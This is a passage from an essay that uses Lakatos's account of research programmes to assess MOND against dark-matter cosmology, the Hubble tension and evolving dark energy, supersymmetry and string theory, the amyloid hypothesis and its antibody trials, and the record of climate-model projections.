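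In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom blamed the law. Milgrom's proposal, Modified Newtonian Dynamics or MOND, changes Newton's prediction only where gravity is extremely weak. If *g*ₙ is the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible matter, the true acceleration *g* is:

- *g* = *g*ₙ where *g*ₙ is much larger than *a*₀
- *g* = √(*a*₀*g*ₙ) where *g*ₙ is much smaller than *a*₀

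The constant *a*₀ is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, roughly one eighty-billionth of the gravity at the Earth's surface. Where Newton's law gives a hundredth of *a*₀, MOND gives a tenth of *a*₀, so gravity is ten times as strong as expected. A star moving in a circle of radius *r* at speed *V* has an acceleration of *V*²/*r*, and far from a galaxy of mass *M* Newton's value is *GM*/*r*², where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant. Putting these into the second formula makes *r* cancel out:

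*V*⁴ = *a*₀*GM*

The orbital speed therefore stays the same at any distance, as astronomers observe. A galaxy with 100 billion times the Sun's mass in stars and gas should have an outer speed of about 200 kilometres a second, and one with a sixteenth of that mass should have half that speed.

### The hard core of each programme

The American astrophysicist David Merritt argued in *A Philosophical Approach to MOND* (2020) that MOND has been more progressive than the standard programme by Lakatos's standards. In *MOND and Methodology* (2022), he places Einstein's theory of gravity in the hard core of the standard programme, and dark matter and dark energy in its protective belt.

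Horvath (2023), in *Contemporary Cosmology from Lakatos' viewpoint*, defines the core differently. It contains the cosmological principle (on the largest scales the universe looks the same everywhere and in every direction), the conservation of energy, and the idea that gravity is a distortion of spacetime. General relativity is only one theory that treats gravity this way, so cosmologists could replace it and keep the core. Horvath does not call the programme degenerating, and thinks nobody can forecast how its anomalies will turn out.

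On Horvath's definition, a version of MOND that treats gravity as distorted spacetime might be just another change to the standard programme's protective belt. Duerr and Wolf (2023) come close to this view in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*. They class such theories as modifications of general relativity within one research tradition, which is Laudan's looser counterpart to a research programme.

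Duerr and Wolf doubt that MOND is a research programme at all, even though Milgrom's postulates look like an obvious hard core: Newton's laws hold at high accelerations, a different rule holds at low ones, and *a*₀ marks the boundary. They argue that the postulates give theorists so little guidance on building a complete theory that the work has proceeded by trial and error, and that MOND therefore lacks a positive heuristic. This criticism is fair for MOND as a theory of the whole universe but less convincing for galaxies, because astronomers could tell from the postulates exactly which quantities to measure and compare.

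### What MOND predicted

Milgrom designed MOND to produce flat rotation curves, so these do not support it, but the link between a galaxy's rotation speed and its mass is better evidence. Astronomers had known since 1977 that brighter spiral galaxies rotate faster, but this rule breaks down for small galaxies that contain more gas than stars. MOND implies that the total mass of stars and gas should rise with the fourth power of the speed, with no scatter. Astronomers first measured this relation in 2000. According to Desmond (2025), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics*, the measured power is between 3.5 and 4, with a scatter of no more than about 25 per cent. If a galaxy's visible mass were proportional to its dark matter, the power would be 3. More elaborate versions of the standard model predict a curved relation and a scatter that astronomers do not see.

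Merritt considers a second prediction the most remarkable. MOND implies that the acceleration at any point in a disc galaxy depends only on the acceleration that Newton's law gives there for the visible matter. Astronomers call this the radial acceleration relation. Desmond describes a test with 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. Once researchers allow for uncertainty about each galaxy's distance, tilt and stellar mass, the scatter around a single curve is about 8 per cent. Milgrom had predicted that every galaxy should lie on one curve and had specified its two ends, but not its middle. Under the standard model, dark matter dominates many of these galaxies, so there is no obvious reason why the visible matter should determine the motion so exactly. Measurements of how galaxies bend the light of objects behind them suggest that the relation continues out to about three million light years.

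When a large study of the mass-discrepancy-acceleration relation attracted attention, Milgrom complained in *MOND impact on and of the recently updated mass-discrepancy-acceleration relation* (2016) that astronomers had looked for the relation because MOND predicted it. By Lakatos's standards, that counts in MOND's favour.

Merritt also argues that these successes are hard to dismiss as fitting because there is only one adjustable constant, *a*₀. Ten galaxies gave a value of 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared in 1991. In the same units, the mass–speed relation in 118 galaxies gave 1.29 in 2016, and a relation between the densities at galaxies' centres gave 1.27. An astronomer can fix *a*₀ from any one of these datasets and test it on the others, which are then use-novel.

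Another prediction concerns the cosmic microwave background, light that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Before then, light and ordinary matter formed a hot fluid, and sound waves in it left slightly hotter and colder patches. A graph of the strength of the temperature variation against patch size has a series of peaks. In 1999 the astronomer Stacy McGaugh calculated that without dark matter the first peak should be about 2.4 times as high as the second. Cosmologists who assumed dark matter had expected 1.5 to 1.9, according to *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)* (2011), a review by Benoit Famaey and McGaugh. The WMAP satellite found 2.34, give or take 0.09, as McGaugh reported in *Confrontation of MOND Predictions with WMAP First Year Data*.

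The standard model could fit this ratio afterwards if the universe contained more ordinary matter than cosmologists had thought. Merritt regards the change as a typical rescue, because the new figure was roughly double what they had inferred from lithium in old stars and from a count of the matter in nearby space. The new figure still disagrees with the lithium measurements, but it was testable, because it implied that the count had missed a lot of ordinary matter. In 2020 a team led by Jean-Pierre Macquart used brief flashes of radio waves from distant galaxies to detect the thin gas the waves had passed through, and found about the expected total, though with a large uncertainty.

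### Where MOND fails

McGaugh's calculation also implied that the third peak would be lower than the second. The measured third peak is 0.97 times as high as the second, compared with about 0.51 predicted for a universe with only ordinary matter, according to *Is MOND an Emergent Effective Law of a Complex Dark Matter Sector?* (2026). In the standard model, the gravity of dark matter raises the third peak. McGaugh wrote in *A Tale of Two Paradigms* (2014) that the third peak clearly refutes the simple model without dark matter. Neither result is a direct test of MOND, because McGaugh had no relativistic version of it and used general relativity without dark matter as a substitute. But MOND's supporters cannot reasonably count the second peak as a success without counting the third as a failure.

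MOND also fails to eliminate the missing mass in clusters of galaxies, though it reduces the amount. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other, and their hot gas, which makes up most of the ordinary matter, has lagged behind the galaxies. The bending of light shows that most of the mass lies with the galaxies, where dark matter would be. Some of MOND's supporters suggest that unseen neutrinos supply the rest, which brings back the kind of assumption the theory was supposed to remove.

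MOND conflicts more sharply with measurements from the Solar System. In MOND, the Milky Way's gravity should slightly distort the orbits of the planets. Desmond reports that measurements of Saturn's orbit from the Cassini spacecraft put the distortion at 3 ± 3, in units of 10⁻²⁷ per second squared, whereas the usual versions of MOND predict about 35. A more abrupt switch between Newtonian gravity and MOND would remove the distortion, but the galaxy data fit only a gradual one. The conflict amounts to about 9σ, or nine standard deviations, and physicists usually want 5σ before they announce a discovery. Dropping galaxies with central bulges from the sample reduces the conflict, but Desmond calls this ad hoc.

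Widely separated pairs of orbiting stars ought to provide a cleaner test. Two Sun-like stars accelerate towards each other at about *a*₀ when they are some 7,000 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun. The usual versions of MOND imply that such pairs move about 20 per cent faster than Newton's laws allow. Of the four analyses Desmond describes, one rejected this prediction at 16σ and another weakly favoured Newton. The other two favoured MOND in some form, with a claimed 5.8σ refutation of Newton in one of them. An undetected third star speeds up a pair and makes it look like evidence for MOND, so the result depends on how well astronomers exclude such cases.

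Merritt and Desmond disagree about one of MOND's supposed successes. MOND predicts how fast stars near the Sun should move up and down through the disc of the Milky Way. Merritt cites studies from 2007 and 2009 that confirmed the prediction, while Desmond cites a later comparison in which dark matter fits the motions and MOND does not.

MOND began as a formula for galaxies, and theorists have since tried to build a relativistic theory that reduces to it. Duerr and Wolf point out that the best-known attempt, TeVeS, has been refuted, and that Merritt concedes that none of these theories has led to a confirmed new prediction. In 2021, Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a theory that does reproduce the microwave background, including the third peak. It uses an extra field that behaves much like dark matter in the early universe, and they chose that field with those data in mind.

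### What the standard model predicted

On his publisher's blog, Merritt wrote that the standard model has "rarely, if ever" made successful new predictions since cosmologists added dark matter around 1980. But McGaugh, who supports MOND, listed three successes in his slides for a 2018 conference at KITP, a physics institute in Santa Barbara. A version of the model from 1995 implied that the universe's expansion was accelerating, and two teams discovered the acceleration in 1998. The model also implied that space is flat, meaning that the angles of even the largest triangles add up to 180 degrees, and the position of the first peak confirmed this. Finally, it predicted a preferred distance between galaxies.

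Merritt counts the acceleration as a failure, because Einstein's equations imply a slowing expansion unless one adds something like Λ. Both accounts are partly right, since a few cosmologists had predicted the acceleration but the field as a whole had not. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that when Joshua Frieman and a colleague began planning a workshop on "missing energy" in 1997, only a few dozen people signed up.

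The distance between galaxies is a clearer success. Sound waves in the early universe should have left a slight excess of galaxy pairs about 500 million light years apart today. Cosmologists can calculate this distance from the microwave background with nothing left to adjust, and galaxy surveys, a quite different kind of evidence, found it in 2005. The polarisation of the microwave background is a similar success, because its pattern follows from the temperature peaks and satellites have measured that pattern. Merritt's "rarely, if ever" is therefore too strong, although it fits the study of individual galaxies, where supporters of the standard model still adjust their simulations until the galaxies look realistic.

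Physicists have not detected dark matter itself. If it consists of particles, some must be passing through every laboratory, and physicists have been looking for them with ever larger detectors for almost forty years. After each failure they can suppose that the particles interact more weakly with ordinary matter than they had assumed. Merritt compares this to the atomic theory before anyone could estimate the size of an atom, when supporters could always say that atoms were too small to detect. But atoms did turn out to exist, so the comparison gives a reason to keep looking as well as a reason to be suspicious.

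### Two values of the Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding today. Astronomers state it as the speed at which galaxies recede for each megaparsec (3.26 million light years) of distance. Fitting the standard model to the Planck satellite's data on the microwave background gives 67.4 ± 0.5 kilometres per second per megaparsec. In 2022 a team led by Adam Riess obtained 73.0 ± 1.0 by comparing the speeds of galaxies with their distances, which astronomers work out from pulsating stars and supernovae. The two values differ by 5.6, about five times their combined uncertainty.

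The lower figure is a prediction of the standard model, so the disagreement is a clear case of Duhem's problem. The distances may be wrong, rather than the model. A team led by Wendy Freedman, using other kinds of stars as well, obtained about 70 in 2025, which is compatible with either figure given its uncertainty. Collisions between neutron stars offer a check, because their gravitational waves reveal the distance directly. Horvath considers this the cleanest method, but astronomers have seen too few collisions to reach the necessary accuracy of about 1 per cent.

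Other cosmologists change the model. One proposal adds a burst of "early dark energy" before the first atoms formed. The universe would then have expanded faster, so the sound waves would have had less time to travel and would have left smaller patches. To look the size they do, the patches would have to be closer to us, which implies a faster expansion today. The extra energy would also change the fine detail of the microwave background. This is a new prediction, but the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile found no sign of the change in results published in 2025. Another proposal, that the first atoms formed slightly earlier than cosmologists think, would also make the patches smaller and can also be tested. *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy (or both)?* (2026) compares it with dark energy that changes over time, an idea that has drawn more attention since 2025.

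### Is dark energy changing?

In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported evidence that dark energy is weakening. They had measured the preferred distance between galaxies at different periods in the universe's history, which shows how fast space was expanding. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and for a cosmological constant *w* is always −1. To test this, they usually let it vary:

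*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the size of the universe compared with today, so *w*₀ is the present value and *w*ₐ describes the change. Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, obtained −0.83 for *w*₀ and −1.23 for *w*ₐ. These values imply that *w* was about −1.45 when the universe was half its present size. Because *w* was then below −1, dark energy would have been becoming denser as space expanded, but it would now be thinning out because *w* is above −1.

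The strength of the evidence for changing dark energy depends on which supernovae cosmologists combine with the DESI data and the microwave background. It was originally as high as 4.2σ but, according to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), fell to about 3.2σ after astronomers recalibrated one supernova sample. The nearby supernovae in that sample come from several older surveys, and an error of a few per cent in their brightness relative to the distant ones could imitate changing dark energy. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found between 2.1σ and 3.7σ, depending on the supernovae and the formula for *w*. Using new data from the South Pole Telescope, *SPT-3G D1* (2026) found evidence below 3σ with two of the three main supernova samples.

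The hint that dark energy is evolving has persisted. In September 2026 Lea, in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported that a new catalogue also pointed to change. In November Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, allowed for possible misjudged uncertainties or shared errors in the surveys, and the 3σ to 4σ preference for evolving dark energy survived. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was "very convinced" by the DESI result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge responded to the team's claim of a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fluke by saying, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong."

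Letting dark energy change over time adds two adjustable parameters to the standard model. At 3.2σ they improve the log-likelihood by about 6.6, well above the two that Akaike's criterion requires, so they justify the extra complexity if the measurements are sound. But cosmologists chose the formula for convenience and fitted the parameters to the data, so the model accommodates the data without having predicted them. Changing dark energy should also alter how quickly matter clumps together. Mukherjee and More included measurements of how matter distorts the images of distant galaxies, and found that the evidence for changing dark energy, 2.4σ without the microwave background, still came mainly from measurements of distance. The proposal does not help with the Hubble constant either, since the fits give about 67 km/s/Mpc or lower, and local measurements give a higher value.

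Another puzzle is how strongly matter has clumped together. In January 2026 the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project that used a telescope in Chile, found that its data mostly fit the standard model. But matter is less clumped than the model predicts from observations of the early universe, and the University of Edinburgh reported that this discrepancy had grown with the full set of data.

### Early galaxies and giant structures

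Horvath cites James Webb Space Telescope observations of galaxies with more than ten billion times the Sun's mass only 300 to 500 million years after the Big Bang. In the standard model, galaxies start small and grow by merging, so they should not have had time to become that massive. The anomaly has since shrunk. The galaxy JADES-GS-z14-0, which we see as it was about 290 million years after the Big Bang, has only some 500 million solar masses in stars. In 2024 a team led by Katherine Chworowsky found that some of the galaxies that had seemed too massive probably owed part of their light to gas falling into black holes. When those galaxies were excluded, none was too massive for the standard model, though there were still about twice as many massive galaxies as expected.

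Cosmologists explain the surplus by supposing that early galaxies turned gas into stars more efficiently, or formed stars in bursts that made small galaxies temporarily bright. They proposed these explanations after the surplus was observed, but astronomers can test one against the other by mapping where the bright galaxies are. Efficient galaxies would sit in rare, heavy clumps of dark matter and therefore close to one another, while small galaxies in a burst would be more spread out. Robert Sanders calculated in 1998 that large galaxies would form this early under MOND. That prediction is to MOND's credit, although it needed assumptions about the expansion of the universe that MOND itself does not supply.

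The other anomalies on Horvath's list threaten the hard core. Under the cosmological principle, matter should look evenly spread over distances greater than about a billion light years. The Hercules–Corona Borealis Great Wall, if it exists, is about ten times as long. Astronomers inferred it from the positions of a few dozen gamma-ray bursts, and some have since questioned whether the pattern is more than chance. Horvath thinks cosmologists could save the principle by restating it as a claim about averages. That would be ad hoc unless they also said how large and how common such structures may be.

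By Lakatos's standards, the record is mixed. On galaxies, the standard programme has mostly explained facts that MOND predicted, which is what Lakatos meant by degeneration. On the universe as a whole, it predicted the preferred distance between galaxies and the polarisation pattern, and MOND has nothing comparable. None of the recent repairs, from early dark energy to changing dark energy, has yet led to a confirmed new prediction, so the programme may be losing momentum. According to *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019), it would be "a bit overhasty" to call ΛCDM degenerating, and no progressive alternative has a stronger record, which still seems right. Duerr and Wolf, who criticise MOND severely, still think its supporters can fairly ask for more time.

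### Supersymmetry and string theory

Supersymmetry once seemed likely to explain dark matter, because the lightest of the partner particles it implies could be the missing matter. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find partners, since light ones would explain why the Higgs boson is not far heavier. The collider has found none since it began taking data in 2010. The theory does not fix the partners' masses, so its supporters can raise them and predict particles just beyond the range already searched. The new predictions keep failing, as they did with Vulcan's changing orbits, so this is a degenerating series by Lakatos's definition.

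*Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (Wells 2026) reports that physicists' confidence in supersymmetry has fallen on average, but that many researchers believe in it as firmly as before. Both reactions can be reasonable, because someone who expected light superpartners has seen a prediction fail, while someone who always thought they were too heavy for the Large Hadron Collider to produce has learned little.

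Versions with very heavy partners fit what Branahl calls stagnation, in which limited instruments rather than false predictions hold a programme back. But a supporter whose predictions keep failing could then escape the charge of degeneration by raising the masses beyond the reach of any collider. To prevent this, one would have to judge heavy versions by the record of the whole series, unless physicists had a reason for the higher masses before the searches failed.

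Branahl also warns that a programme may be trying to explain something that needs no explanation. Kepler tried to derive the planets' distances from the Sun by fitting regular solids inside one another, but the distances are accidents of how the Solar System formed. If the Higgs boson's mass is a similar accident, one of the main reasons for expecting light partner particles disappears.

String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and includes gravity, is a better example of stagnation. Its characteristic energies are about 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider, far out of reach. In the 1990s its supporters made theoretical progress by finding that several apparently separate string theories were connected, but this predicted nothing observable. Its best-known rival, loop quantum gravity, has no experimental support either. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues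 that a long, unsuccessful search for alternatives is some evidence for a theory. Branahl does not count this as empirical progress, and a shortage of alternatives may only mean that the problem is hard or that few people have worked on other approaches.

String theory also costs much less to pursue than supersymmetry. String theorists need little more than salaries, whereas looking for heavier superpartners requires a new collider, which Branahl prices at 20 billion dollars. A funder who thought the two theories equally likely to be true could therefore keep supporting string theory but refuse to build a collider for supersymmetry alone.

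## What do the disputes over Alzheimer's disease and climate models show?

Critics say that predictions from two other widely held views have failed. Most Alzheimer's researchers have long thought that a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta starts the disease, although a sizeable minority rejected this view, so it was never quite a consensus. Critics say that a long run of failed drug trials has shown it to be wrong. Nearly all climate scientists think that greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the Earth, and critics say that the field's models exaggerate the warming. In both disputes, supporters of the accepted view blamed failed predictions on auxiliary hypotheses, and researchers have since tested some of those explanations.

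### The amyloid hypothesis

In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid-beta forms clumps called plaques between nerve cells, and another protein, tau, forms tangles inside the cells. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the "amyloid cascade" hypothesis, that the buildup of amyloid-beta leads to the tangles, then to the death of nerve cells, and finally to dementia. The best evidence for this is genetic. Some families inherit mutations that cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and these mutations change either the protein that amyloid-beta is cut from or an enzyme that does the cutting. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for that protein, and nearly all of them develop plaques by about the age of 40.

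If the hypothesis is right, a drug that removes amyloid or stops the body making it should slow the disease. But the hypothesis does not specify how much amyloid the drug must remove, how early, or how much the disease would slow. Researchers had to supply these details as auxiliary hypotheses, and could blame any of them when a drug failed.

The drugs tested in the first large trials did not slow patients' decline. In 2010 Eli Lilly stopped testing semagacestat, which blocks an enzyme that helps produce amyloid-beta, because patients taking it declined faster than those on placebo. Merck's verubecestat, which blocks a different enzyme, lowered amyloid-beta in the spinal fluid by more than 60 per cent, but patients with mild to moderate dementia who took it declined as fast as those on placebo. Merck ended the trial in 2017.

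Companies also developed antibodies, which bind to amyloid so that the immune system can clear it. Bapineuzumab failed in 2012, solanezumab in 2012 and again in 2016, crenezumab in 2019 and gantenerumab in 2022. Aducanumab slowed decline in only one of two matching trials. US regulators approved it in 2021 amid fierce criticism, and its maker, Biogen, withdrew it in 2024.

Defenders of the hypothesis offer three explanations for these failures. Hoffman's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer's drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* collects these explanations from Australian specialists. The neurologist Chris Rowe says only about 0.1 per cent of an injected antibody reaches the brain, so the early doses were far too low. He adds that some antibodies attacked the wrong form of amyloid. The psychiatrist Steve Macfarlane thinks many patients in the early trials already had too much brain damage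 to benefit.

Researchers can test the explanations about dose and target without waiting to see whether patients improve. A PET scan with a radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques shows how much plaque a person has. The unit is the centiloid, on a scale where 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with Alzheimer's dementia. Santos and da Silva (2026), in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease*, gathered the scan results for seven antibodies:

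| Antibody | Plaque removed (centiloids) | Patients whose plaque fell below the trial's threshold | Slowed decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donanemab | 88 | 80% | slightly |
| Lecanemab | 59 | 67% | slightly |
| Aducanumab (two trials) | 64 and 54 | 48% and 31% | in one trial |
| Gantenerumab (two trials) | 66 and 56 | 28% and 27% | not significantly |
| Bapineuzumab | none | – | no |
| Solanezumab | none | – | no |
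| Crenezumab | none | – | no |

The thresholds differ slightly between trials, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The last three antibodies did not remove plaque, so their failures are poor evidence about what happens when plaque disappears. Because the three drugs share this fault, their failures are not independent evidence against the hypothesis. The failures do count against the judgement of the people who expected the drugs to work.

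The explanation about disease stage takes much longer to test. Merck gave verubecestat to people with only mild memory problems, and by some measures their thinking got worse. In the A4 trial, people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms received solanezumab for more than four years and declined as fast as the placebo group. But amyloid rose in both groups, so the trial could not show whether removing it early would help.

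### Lecanemab and donanemab

Lecanemab seemed at first to be another failure. Its developers had required an 80 per cent probability that the drug slowed decline by at least a quarter after a year, but a mid-sized trial put the probability at only 64 per cent. Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz (2026) include this missed criterion in their review, *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*. The developers then ran a larger trial, choosing a different main outcome before they saw its results.

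That trial recruited 1,795 people with mild cognitive impairment (memory problems that do not yet disrupt daily life) or mild dementia, all with signs of amyloid in the brain. They received lecanemab or a placebo every two weeks for 18 months. The main outcome was the score on CDR-SB, a scale of memory and everyday functioning from 0 to 18, where higher scores mean worse symptoms. Van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues reported in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) that the average score worsened by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27 per cent. If the placebo group declined steadily, it had worsened by 1.21 points after about 13 months, so 18 months of treatment delayed the decline by about five months.

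*Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of donanemab in 1,736 people at 277 centres in eight countries. The main outcome was a 144-point scale that combines thinking and daily activities. After 76 weeks the donanemab group had declined 2.9 points less than the placebo group, and 3.3 points less among patients with low or medium levels of tau. On the CDR-SB scale the difference was about 0.7 points.

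Critics argue that patients would not notice differences of this size. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* (2025) points out that the donanemab trial had its own threshold for a difference that matters, 5 points for people with mild cognitive impairment and 9 for those with mild dementia, and that the result was well below it. Estimates of the smallest important difference on CDR-SB are about 1 point and 2 points for the same groups, and neither drug reaches them. Santos and da Silva accept these thresholds as the best yardstick available, but note that researchers derived them from drugs that relieve symptoms. The thresholds may undervalue a drug that slows the disease, since its benefit could grow with time.

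The drugs can also cause brain swelling, which scans showed in about 13 per cent of people on lecanemab, against 2 per cent on placebo, and in 24 per cent of those on donanemab. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some patients died. Swelling lets some patients and doctors guess who is receiving the drug, which could influence their answers to questions about memory and daily life, though nobody knows how much this affected the results.

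### The Cochrane review

In April 2026 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 17 trials of the seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. According to Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, the effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months was "trivial". The reviewers added that removing amyloid did not seem to bring meaningful benefits and that future research should turn to other mechanisms.

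Defenders of the drugs objected to averaging antibodies that clear plaque with others that do not. Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026) made this objection in *Letter to the editor* on behalf of the European Association of Nuclear Medicine. Several of them have received payments from makers of these drugs, but Santos and da Silva raise the same objection. Santos and da Silva think that Cochrane calculated the average correctly, but that an average dominated by ineffective antibodies cannot show what removing plaque does.

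Cochrane's reviewers replied that they had also analysed each antibody separately, and that every antibody's effect fell below the thresholds for a noticeable benefit. They added that gantenerumab and aducanumab did remove amyloid. Gantenerumab is awkward for defenders because it removed about as much plaque as lecanemab but did not significantly slow decline. Defenders can say that patients benefit only when their plaque falls below a certain level, which few people on gantenerumab reached. This is possible, but it is an extra assumption that researchers adopted partly to explain results they already had.

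A simpler explanation is that the benefit is small and some trials missed it. Santos and da Silva cite an analysis of several trials that puts the benefit at about 0.06 points on CDR-SB for every 10 centiloids of amyloid removed. At that rate, gantenerumab should have slowed decline by about 0.40 and 0.34 points in its two trials. The measured differences were 0.31 and 0.19, but they are so uncertain that they are compatible with both the predicted benefit and no effect. The agreement is not an independent check, because the analysis included the gantenerumab trials.

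At the same rate, a patient would have to lose about 167 centiloids of plaque to gain one full point, and the typical patient has only about 100. This suggests that removing all the plaque from people who already have symptoms would not produce a noticeable benefit within 18 months, though it might over a longer period.

Three-year follow-up studies suggest that the gap does widen. People who took donanemab from the start scored 1.2 points better than a comparison group of patients from outside the trial. But the drug's maker ran the study, and people who volunteer for a trial and stay in it for three years may differ from other patients. Comparing people who started the drug at the beginning with those who switched to it from placebo is safer, because the two groups were originally assigned at random. The early starters were 27 per cent less likely to move to the next stage of the disease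 at any given time. However, treated patients' decline did not slow as time went on.

Cochrane's reviewers have a strong case that the benefit is too small to justify wide use of the drugs. Their case against the amyloid hypothesis is weaker, because in two large trials with outcomes fixed in advance, the antibodies that clear plaque best also slowed decline. But patients with little remaining plaque went on getting worse, which is strong evidence against the claim that amyloid drives the disease throughout. *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* reports that scans found no significant difference in tau between the donanemab and placebo groups, which is also hard to reconcile with that claim. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that amyloid starts the disease, which then largely continues by itself.

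The weaker claim implies that removing plaque should help much more if treatment begins before symptoms do. Two trials are testing this, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 with donanemab and AHEAD 3-45 with lecanemab, and neither had reported results by September 2026. The trial registry lists about 3,000 participants for the donanemab trial and an expected completion date of November 2027. If a drug clears the plaques before symptoms begin and the treated participants still decline as fast as those on placebo, supporters can no longer blame the dose or the target, and it would be hard to blame the stage of the disease. They could still say that treatment must begin earlier, so they should specify now how early it must begin.

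### Past climate projections

A climate model is a computer program that uses physical laws to calculate how the atmosphere, oceans and land respond to a change such as an increase in carbon dioxide. Modellers use it to make projections, which are forecasts of how much the temperature will rise if emissions follow a certain path. A projection can therefore fail because the model is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed.

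In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues separated these two sources of error. They compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures recorded after each was published. Ten agreed with the observations. According to Skeptical Science, a website that answers common objections to climate research, four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

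They then allowed for the emissions. Each model starts from an assumed radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. If *ΔT* is the warming and *ΔF* the increase in forcing over the same period, they calculated:

implied response = 3.7 × *ΔT* / *ΔF*

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubling carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Suppose a model projects 1.0 °C of warming from a forcing of 2.0 watts per square metre, but the forcing rises by only 1.5 and the Earth warms by 0.75 °C. The projected warming was a third too high, but the implied response is 1.85 °C in both cases, so the model's physics was right.

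Judged this way, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. The best-known example is James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988, which gave about 50 per cent more warming than occurred. Hansen had expected much more methane, and more of the chlorofluorocarbons that governments then phased out to protect the ozone layer, but the model's response to a given forcing was close to the observed one.

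Blaming the emissions is easy to defend, although it resembles the excuses that Lakatos distrusted. Scientists measure greenhouse gases in the air without using a climate model. Hausfather and colleagues also applied the same correction to every projection, so it could have made a model look worse if its errors had happened to cancel. The test is not very severe, however, because estimates of forcing are uncertain, and a model can agree more easily with an uncertain estimate. They are uncertain mainly because nobody knows exactly how much air pollution cools the Earth.

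The early projections were the riskiest. The Earth had not warmed between the 1940s and 1970, so someone who extended the recent record would have forecast little change. By 2007 the same method would have given about as much warming as the models did, so a correct projection from that year is weaker evidence. The 17 projections are also not independent successes, because later modellers built on earlier models and all the models are tested against the same temperature record.

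### Slower warming after 1998

Critics of climate models most often cite an apparent failure that began in 1998. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that the surface had warmed by only 0.05 °C a decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with an average of 0.12 °C a decade since 1951. Of 114 model simulations, 111 showed faster warming than was observed from 1998 to 2012.

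The choice of starting date explains part of the difference. An unusually strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot. The IPCC gave a warming rate of 0.14 °C a decade for the fifteen years beginning in 1996, nearly three times the rate for the fifteen years beginning in 1998. But even the higher rate was still below the roughly 0.2 °C a decade that the models simulated.

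Climate scientists proposed several further explanations, and two of them led to good tests. In 2013 Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie suggested that cool conditions in the tropical Pacific had hidden the warming. When they set temperatures in the eastern tropical Pacific, about 8 per cent of the Earth's surface, to their observed values in a climate model, the model reproduced the slowdown. This implied that fast warming would resume once the cool conditions ended. It did within a few years, and the ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest on record.

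The other explanation was an error in the measurements. Ships had once taken most sea temperature readings, but buoys, which give slightly cooler readings, were replacing them. In 2015 scientists at a US government agency corrected for this and found more warming, and some politicians accused them of manipulating the data. In 2017 Hausfather and colleagues built separate records from buoys, robotic floats and satellites, none of which mixed ship and buoy readings. All three agreed better with the corrected record than with the old one. Some climate scientists still think the surface did warm more slowly for a time, but few now take this as evidence that the models overestimate long-term warming.

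### Models that run hot

A more serious problem appeared around 2019, when modelling groups released a new generation of models. In about a fifth of them, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the Earth by more than 5 °C. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely range for this warming at 2.5 to 4 °C, using evidence from past climates, the temperature record and the physics of clouds. One of the models above 5 °C also simulated a last ice age far colder than the geological evidence allows. Its developers had not used that evidence to build the model.

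The IPCC had tended to average all the models, but in 2021 it relied on those that agreed with the warming already observed, and checked the result against other evidence. This repair was sensible, but because scientists chose these models for matching past warming, only later temperatures can test them.

Climate models have also, on average, simulated faster warming in the middle layers of the atmosphere than satellites have measured since 1979, especially in the tropics. RealClimate's *Climate model projections compared to observations* compares the models with records that four research groups derived from the satellite data. The four records differ because the satellites drift and their instruments age, so errors in the data may explain part of the discrepancy. The surface of the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled slightly in recent decades, although most models projected warming, and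 this difference is also unexplained.

### The US Department of Energy's report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, researchers whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen. They argued that projections exaggerate future warming because the models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide and the scenarios assume implausibly high emissions.

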